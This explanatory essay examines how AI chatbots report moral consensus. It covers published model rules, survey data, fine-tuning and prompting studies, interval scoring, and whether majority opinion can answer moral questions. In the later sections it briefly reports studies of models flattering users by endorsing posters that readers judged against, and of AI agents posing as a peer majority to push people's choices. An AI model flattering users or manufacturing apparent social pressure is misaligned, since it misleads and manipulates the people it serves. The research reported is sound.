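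OpenAI also says that the factual parts of an answer should not change with how a user phrases a question. This rule would be easy to test. A model should give the same estimate of how many Americans condemn gambling whether the user hates casinos or loves them.

Vague reports of opinion are easy to miss, even in an answer that OpenAI presents as a good example. The answer describes the jirga, a tribal council in Afghanistan, and includes the claim that jirgas "remain important to many communities", with no figure or source. The claim is weak and very likely true, but a reader can't tell from it how many communities value jirgas.

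OpenAI has since updated the rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update of August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The first change seems to apply when a user's question assumes a false consensus, for instance by asking why everyone considers gambling immoral.

Published rules are also an imperfect guide to what models do. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that only explicit instructions can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, but that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It released a set of test scenarios to track where the models' behavior differs from the Spec.

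Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should represent several perspectives where consensus is lacking, but the guidance doesn't specify whose agreement counts. For example, nearly all Nigerians condemn homosexuality, while very few Swedes do. If agreement within the user's country were enough, Claude could treat the question as settled in both countries, with opposite answers. If consensus had to be worldwide, the rule would apply to the question in every country.

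## What makes the reports more accurate?

The most direct way to correct a model's estimate of a moral consensus is to look up a survey. If no survey exists, developers can train the model on other surveys, ask it a more precise question, or have it give a range instead of a single figure.

### Looking the figure up

A model with a search tool can find Pew's result for gambling and quote it instead of estimating it. This takes one search, and the answer is as accurate as the survey if the search finds the right page. No published study appears to have measured how often searches find the right page for questions about moral opinion.

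The closest test is *LongDA* (2026), which gives AI agents the raw data and documentation of 17 US national surveys and asks them 505 questions. The surveys cover subjects such as health, education and work, not morality. Raw data are also harder to use than a published table, because the agent has to find the right item, weight the answers and leave out refusals. Several teams that tested models against the World Values Survey made mistakes in leaving out refusals.

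A search can also return a real figure that answers a different question, such as one from the wrong year, one from a poll with different answer options, or one for the median country when the claim is about everyone.

If no poll matches, a model might use the closest one it can find. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a crude version of this. For each World Values Survey question and country, a program found the most similar question and country in a stored set and copied the percentages. It averaged 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while Llama 3 8B scored 0.61 without any lookup.

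A model could use related polls more sensibly than by copying them, but the evidence for that isn't encouraging either. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, showed models the real results of the five most similar questions, and Llama 3 70B's average error rose from 0.138 to 0.166. The rise may be partly due to a change in answer format. The models had to write out percentages, which base models like these often do badly, whereas the percentages were otherwise taken from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. Current assistants may do better, but until someone tests them, it's safer to quote a poll only if it matches the claim's population, act and answer options.

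### Training on survey results

Suh and colleagues' main experiment was to train models further on survey results, a process called fine-tuning. They used 3,229 questions from Pew's American panel, with separate results for 22 groups such as Republicans, Hindus and college graduates. For each question and group, they adjusted the model to reduce

Σ *H*(*j*) log(*H*(*j*) ÷ *M*(*j*))

*H*(*j*) is again the survey's share for option *j*, and *M*(*j*) is the model's share, taken from its letter probabilities. The sum is zero when the two match for every option, and it grows most when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose.

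They then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys they had left out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, where lower is better.

| Model | Pew: before | Pew: after | General Social Survey: before | General Social Survey: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
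| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |

Training cut the error on the new Pew questions by 32% to 40%. The researchers claim up to 46%, but these scores don't support that. The models also improved on groups missing from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29. The remaining error is about three times the 0.031 error from resampling the survey's own respondents.

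Suh and colleagues don't report a separate score for moral questions. The closest topic they report is American families, with 43 questions. Mistral's error on those questions fell from 0.188 to 0.125, which is still well above its average error.

More training data would help, but slowly. By one estimate, 25 times as many questions would bring Mistral's error down to 0.07. The training set drew on 53 Pew surveys, and Pew runs about 20 a year, so its panel would need more than 60 years to produce that many questions.

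Cao and colleagues did the same kind of training across 46 countries, using 150 World Values Survey questions. They also tested prompts that named a randomly chosen wrong country. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average Wasserstein distance, scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
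| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.082 |

On new questions, more than 90% of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. So the model had mostly learned how survey answers are usually distributed, and very little about what people in a particular country think of a subject it hadn't trained on.

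The new questions were all about politics. Cao and colleagues also had 23 questions on ethical values, but they used them only to monitor training and published no results for them. Ramezani and Xu got good results on moral questions, but they used GPT-2.

The trained Llama model estimated percentages more accurately, but it still didn't reliably identify a country's most common answer. On a separate Pew survey, it did so about 56% of the time, up from about 46%, so a chatbot that used it to report what most people there think would often be wrong.

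### Asking a better question

Changing the prompt can provide some of the benefit of training. When Cao and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to write out the percentages for new questions in familiar countries, its similarity to the survey rose from 0.585 to 0.735. Training raised it to 0.777, so the prompt change alone achieved over three-quarters of the improvement. The exact fraction is uncertain because three of the five scores they report for this prompt are identical to another model's, which looks like a copying mistake. But the improvement is consistent with Dillion and colleagues' comparison of methods.

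It also helps to ask explicitly about other people. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared three ways of mentioning a country in the prompt. With no country mentioned, GPT-5.4's answers differed from the survey results by 0.343 on average. Telling it that the user came from the country reduced this only to 0.336. Telling it to answer as a person from there reduced the difference to 0.313, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer reduced it to 0.270. The three prompts ranked the same way for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but they worked equally well for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

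Only 24 of the 101 questions were about morality and worldview, and the gains were mostly on subjects such as religion and gender roles. The models also gave a single answer each time, so even the best possible answer would differ from some people's answers wherever people disagree. Asking the models what share of people would choose each answer would remove that limit.

Adding a date seems to help less, since Daryani and colleagues found that naming the survey year hardly improved the estimates. The date and the answer options are still worth including because the question has several correct answers without them. A complete question would be "What percentage of US adults in 2025 would call gambling morally acceptable, morally wrong, or not a moral issue?"

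Users rarely ask anything like that. A developer could instead have the model answer such a question privately before it writes "most people", though the reply would be slower. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces false claims of consensus.

### Ranges that hedging can't win

Pew has no figure for how many Kenyans accept in vitro fertilization. If a search found no other poll, a model could still give a useful answer, such as "I found no survey on this, but I'd guess between 30% and 60% of Kenyans would call it unacceptable." Such answers are hard to score, because a model that always gave a range of 0% to 100% would never be wrong.

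Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, use a rule that penalizes both wide ranges and misses. For a range from *l* to *u*, the score is

*S* = (*u* − *l*) + (2 ÷ *α*) × *d*

where *d* is how far the true figure falls outside the range (zero if it is inside) and *α* is how often the model expects to miss. For a 90% range, *α* is 0.1, so each point of width costs 1 and each point of a miss costs 20. Lower scores are better. They apply the rule to logarithms because their questions range from fractions to millions, but percentages can use it as it stands.

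For example, 29% of Americans call gambling wrong. A range of 20% to 40% scores 20, and a range of 0% to 100% scores 100. A range of 35% to 45% is narrower but scores 130, because it misses by six points.

The next table shows why honest ranges do best over many questions. It assumes a model whose estimates have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Range around the estimate | How often it contains the truth | Average score |
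|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 38% | 89 |
| ±10 points | 68% | 53 |
| ±16 points | 89% | 41 |
| ±30 points | 99.7% | 60 |
| Always 0% to 100% | 100% | 100 |

A model scores best when its ranges contain the truth about as often as stated. Smaller errors also help, since lower scores are better and halving the model's errors would halve its best possible score.

Models currently give ranges that are much too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical forecasts and let them search news articles. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the truth 79.1% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that 99% ranges on estimation questions contained the truth only 65% of the time. In *CausalDS* (2026), where agents estimated causal effects from data, every model's 95% ranges contained the truth less than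 95% of the time. None of these tests covers moral opinion, but ranges for questions such as Kenyan views on IVF are probably too narrow as well.

Qin and Andriushchenko found that models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were worse, which makes the ranges correctable. A developer can work out how much wider the ranges should have been on questions with known answers, then widen new ones accordingly. Epstein and colleagues did this with a method called conformal prediction, which restored 99% coverage and cut the average score by 54%. The correction is reliable only if the new questions resemble the old ones, so a developer who calibrated a model on American polls would have no guarantee that the correction would work for Kenya.

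A model also needs a reason to decline when it can't tell which side the majority is on. Suppose a correct claim about a majority earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and declining earns nothing. Making the claim pays only if its probability of being right is greater than

*k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

With *k* = 3, the model should make the claim only if it is more than 75% sure. On Pew's 2025 survey, excluding the 19 results that are too close to call, a model that always said "most people there don't think it's wrong" would be right 63% of the time and lose almost half a point per claim. A model that was right 90% of the time would gain 0.6 points per claim. A model that always declined would score zero, between the other two.

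### When simulated answers can stand in for people

Researchers can also fill a gap in the surveys by having a model simulate the answers. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) proposes three cheap checks to run before paying for human answers. In tests on models simulating how harmful men and women would find 160 claims, no model passed all three checks.

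One way to find errors without a survey is to check whether a model's reports are logically consistent. A population's average opinion has to lie between the averages of the groups that make it up. If a model reports that 60% of women, 50% of men and 65% of people overall disapprove of pornography, at least one of those figures must be wrong.

The second check is whether answers stay the same after minor updates to the model, and often they didn't. When GPT-3.5 simulated men's ratings of claims about abortion, the average moved by 1.25 points between June and November 2023.

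The third check compares the simulation with what experts expect, for example that men and women will disagree about abortion but not about whether a circle is round. GPT-3.5 produced a gender gap on both questions, and GPT-4 produced one on neither. This check is risky for moral opinion because an expert might reject a surprising but correct estimate, such as one showing that most Swedes condemn marijuana. The other two checks can accept a wrong estimate, because a model's answers can be consistent and stable without being accurate.

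Passing such checks therefore doesn't make simulated answers a substitute for real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for using them that way. The model must not have seen the test questions in training, or its accuracy on them won't carry over to new ones. Its errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. In a simulation the paper cites, AI labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the truth only about 40% of the time. In moral surveys, comparisons between countries fail the second condition if the model's errors are larger outside the West.

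They conclude that simulated answers alone are suitable for exploration, such as trying out a questionnaire, but that confirming a result takes human answers too. Researchers can combine the two by using a small human sample to correct a large simulated one:

corrected share = simulated share + (real share − simulated share among the people interviewed)

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 Kenyans and 45% of them disapprove of IVF. Researchers then interview 400 Kenyans and find that 33% disapprove, but the model had predicted 43% for the same people. The model's estimate was 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected share is 45 − 10, or 35%. This correction removes the model's bias on average, however large, as long as both samples represent the same population.

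*QuEst* (2025) uses a related method on a Pew question about whether legal same-sex marriage is good for society, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) covers 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey. But the gains so far are small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which would narrow the margin of error by only about 6%.

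The reason is that models predict individuals badly. With a very large number of simulated answers and the best weighting, a human sample of *n* is worth about

*n* ÷ (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between people's real answers and the model's predictions for them. Doubling the value of a sample would require a correlation of about 0.71. Interviewing even 400 Kenyans also takes far longer than a chatbot has to answer, so this is a way for pollsters to produce more figures, which models could then look up.

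### One claim rewritten

Suppose a Kenyan user asks for advice about leaving a marriage, and the model's draft reply includes the sentence "Most people think divorce is wrong." With a population, year, figure and source, it becomes:

"In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 30% of Kenyan adults called getting a divorce morally unacceptable."

The figure contradicts the draft, so the model would have to drop the word "most". It could keep the word for a user in India, where the same survey found 65%.

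## Can a report of opinion answer a moral question?

Suppose a Kenyan user asks a chatbot whether divorce is wrong, and it replies that 30% of Kenyan adults called divorce morally unacceptable in 2025. The user still doesn't know whether divorce is wrong, and a better model or a larger survey wouldn't help, because the figure is already accurate.

### The case for answering with opinion data

The main argument for such replies is that people can check them. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards that AI systems' statements should meet, asks systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. An evaluator can apply that rule to a claim about Kenyans by looking up Pew's table, but would have to take a side to apply it to "divorce is wrong". *Truthful AI* also warns that political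 interests could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness. On disputed questions, a system can report survey results instead.

Reporting opinion also seems to avoid imposing the developer's morality. If a company trains its model to call gambling wrong, everyone who asks gets that company's view, including people in countries where few agree with it.

The user may also not know the figure, since people in many countries overestimate how many of their compatriots condemn homosexuality. The true figure can help a gay person decide whether to come out to the neighbors, whatever the right moral view is. But this is as much a reason to report opinion alongside a moral answer as to report it instead of one.

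### When the majority is wrong

Delphi was a research model that produced moral verdicts after training on people's judgments of everyday situations. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its verdict on not going to church after telling someone you'd be there was "It's rude". Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning it represented what people think. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues reply that a system is prescribing when it outputs moral judgments, whatever its training data describe.

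They also object that averaged judgments often reflect the majority or the status quo, which can be wrong. Their examples include the defense of slavery in the 19th-century United States and the prejudice against Roma that most people in some parts of Europe hold today.

Reporting a percentage avoids Delphi's mistake, because describing a prejudice doesn't endorse it. But suppose a landlord asks whether it is wrong to turn away a Roma family and is told only that most local people see nothing wrong with it. The answer may be true, but the landlord can use it as an excuse and has been given no reason to reconsider.

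Repeating current opinion could also slow moral change. *Truthful AI* acknowledges that truthfulness standards could make existing views harder to revise. Talat and colleagues argue that a society forms its ethics through debate and dissent, and that a machine returning the average view leaves these out. However, accurate figures can weaken a status quo that survives because people misjudge what others believe.

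### Whose opinion counts?

If someone answers a moral question by reporting opinion, their choice of population can determine the answer. The majority view can change when countries are counted instead of people, as it did for homosexuality among adults who gave Pew an answer. A Nigerian living in Sweden belongs to one society where 96% condemn homosexuality and another where 5% do, and survey results can't establish which society's view should guide them.

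The choice of whom to poll can also exclude the people most affected. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked married Saudi men whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. They had good reason to ask men, because husbands there commonly have the final say. But as an answer to the moral question, a poll of husbands would leave out the women whose freedom is at stake.

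A model could report the moral opinions of several populations and let the user choose among them. The user can then see that there is a choice to make, but has several conflicting figures and no guidance on how to weigh them.

It is also unclear who is responsible for an answer based on opinion. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's judgments don't belong to any particular person or company. A developer whose model answers with poll results could similarly present its own choice of survey, country and question as public opinion.

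### When users hear a verdict

Someone who asks "Is it wrong?" expects a yes or a no, and "most people say so" sounds like a yes. *Truthful AI* proposes judging statements partly by how listeners understand them. By that standard, an accurate report of opinion could still convey a moral claim that nobody has checked. A response on the Alignment Forum, *truthfulness standards and credibility*, points out that a narrower rule against explicit falsehoods may not cover other ways of misleading people, so such a rule could miss this problem.

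The model could add, "This describes what Kenyans think, not whether they are right." That would make the text unambiguous, though users might still treat the majority's view as the answer.

Researchers also sometimes treat people's opinions as the answer to a moral question. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study of AI flattery that used Reddit posts whose readers had clearly judged against the poster. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases, which the study treats as evidence of flattery. The readers' consensus is a reasonable standard if they are usually right, but a model that correctly disagreed with them would also be counted as flattering the poster.

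### If majority belief is evidence

Some people think widespread moral agreement is evidence of moral truth, just as many people's guesses can be evidence of an object's weight. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge an ox's weight was very close to the real weight. Talat and colleagues call the comparison with morality a category error because morality, unlike the ox's weight, has no single answer that anyone can verify. Someone who believes in moral facts may reject part of that objection, but they still can't check the crowd's reliability by measuring whether gambling is wrong.

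Reliability matters enormously, as a theorem by the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet shows. If *n* people, an odd number, judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. With 1,001 people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same poll could therefore be strong evidence for either answer, depending on how often each person is right, which no poll measures.

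People's moral views aren't independent either, because they share parents, clergy, schools and media. If the correlation between any two people's chances of being right is 0.1, the 1,001 answers are only about as informative as

1,001 ÷ (1 + 1,000 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent ones. Even if each person is right 55% of the time, the majority is then right only a little over 60% of the time.

On this view, an accurate percentage is useful only with some knowledge of how people reached their opinions. Agreement between societies with different religions and histories is better evidence than equal agreement within one church. Majorities in all 25 of Pew's countries disapprove of affairs, while disapproval of homosexuality varies enormously from country to country, so these opinions are stronger evidence about the morality of affairs than about that of homosexuality. To draw a conclusion about homosexuality,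 someone would have to decide which countries' opinions are more reliable, which is hard to do without already having a moral view.

Past mistakes such as the defense of slavery show that majority belief can be misleading evidence, so it can't settle a moral question by itself. These mistakes don't refute the idea that majority belief is evidence.

### If majority belief makes an act wrong

A simple form of moral relativism holds that an act is wrong in a society if most of its members condemn it. On this view, an accurate poll would answer the moral question. The poll would have to be very precise where opinion is almost evenly split, because an error of two points could make a permissible act appear wrong. It would also have to cover the right society, and its results can't show which society that is.

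A serious problem with this view is that it implies that slavery was permissible wherever most people accepted it, and that reformers are mistaken until a majority agrees with them.

A report of opinion can more plausibly answer a question about convention. Whether breaking a promise to go to church is rude depends partly on what people in the community expect. But a convention may depend on what people think others expect, rather than on what they privately believe. If most men privately accept women working but think their neighbors object, a poll of private opinion can miss the norm that governs their behavior.

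Others might tie morality to what people would believe after informed debate. An ordinary survey doesn't measure that either, since it records what people think now.

### What a true figure changed in Saudi Arabia

Bursztyn and colleagues studied such a misjudgment among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended sessions of about 30 people from the same area, and the average participant knew about half of the others. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They also guessed how many others in their session agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About three-quarters guessed too low.

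The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true results for their session. All the men could either take a $5 gift card or sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a one-day interviewing job. They could work by phone from home, or in malls for 20% more pay. The company told a randomly chosen group of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. The table shows the approximate results of both experiments.

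| Outcome | Without the figure (%) | With the figure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Men who signed their wives up for the job service | 23 | 32 |
| Wives who had applied for a job outside the home months later | 6 | 16 |
| Wives who had interviewed for one | 1 | 6 |
| Women who chose the mall job | 18 | 33 |
| Women who turned up for the mall job | 15 | 26 |

The results for wives come from phone calls to their husbands three to five months later, which missed about a quarter of the men. The sample was also too small to show whether more wives found work.

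The figure probably worked by changing what men expected others to think of them, since most already supported women working. Among those who had underestimated support, sign-ups rose from 21% to about 33%. Among the others, the information made no difference. Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask for the men's own opinions again, so some may have changed their minds. But the 87% figure was evidence that their neighbors thought women should be allowed to work, not an argument for allowing it.

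*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation. The patterns differed markedly on three questions about how women's work affects the family, so correcting one belief about the majority may reveal little about people's beliefs on a closely related question.

Most attempts to influence people with majority figures seem to work less well. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) cites an analysis of 89 randomized trials that found largely no average effect from norm messages in texts, posters and print. The Saudi figure may have been unusually effective because it surprised people and, in the first experiment, described men they knew.

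### When an AI supplies the majority

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could make such messages more persuasive by presenting them in conversation. They showed 61 community health workers in rural India the same health advice in four forms: as a neutral statement, as a description of what their colleagues often do, as stories from colleagues, and as instructions from the health department. The workers liked the stories most, but often trusted them even when the advice was wrong. They liked the instructions least, but this form made them more likely to question bad advice.

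An AI can also create the appearance of a majority that doesn't represent any real group of people. Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, had 29 people discuss donating to charity with five AI agents. When the agents' profiles resembled the participant's in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04. When the profiles were dissimilar, average donations rose from $0.16 to $0.38. One participant explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

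The agents also argued for donating, and the experiment had no comparison group without agents, so it can't isolate the effect of the apparent majority. It does suggest that people may feel pressure from a group even when its members are chatbots.

A much larger experiment suggests that AI persuades people more by providing information than by appealing to what others think. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade British adults on political issues using eight strategies, one of which was to say that others agree. Telling the model to provide information added 2.3 percentage points to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive. No other strategy, including the appeal to others, added more than 1.4 points.

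An AI can also influence moral judgments without mentioning a majority. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. Some were on a video call with six actors and answered after four of them had given the same scripted answer. Others answered after a supposed AI had given its scripted answer. The AI had about as much influence as the actors when it gave reasons, and significantly less when it didn't. But the paper's description of how it measured conformity is confusing, because it takes the reference answers from a control group whose answers the script was meant to oppose. The AI's weaker influence without reasons also conflicts with *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, in which advice influenced people even without an argument.

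None of these experiments tests whether users treat a verdict on a moral question the same way they treat an accurate figure for the majority opinion on it.

### What accuracy contributes

The true figure might help the Kenyan user worry less about the neighbors' judgment. A false figure could influence the user just as much, so a report has to be accurate to inform the user honestly. But correcting an estimate from 60% to 30% only makes the description of Kenyans' opinions more accurate. It doesn't answer the user's question about divorce unless majority opinion determines what is wrong.

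To answer the moral question, a model would need to discuss reasons, such as what the spouses promised each other, how they treat each other and what would happen to any children. It could then give a view or openly decline to give one. The same reply can include the survey result as a fact about what Kenyans think.
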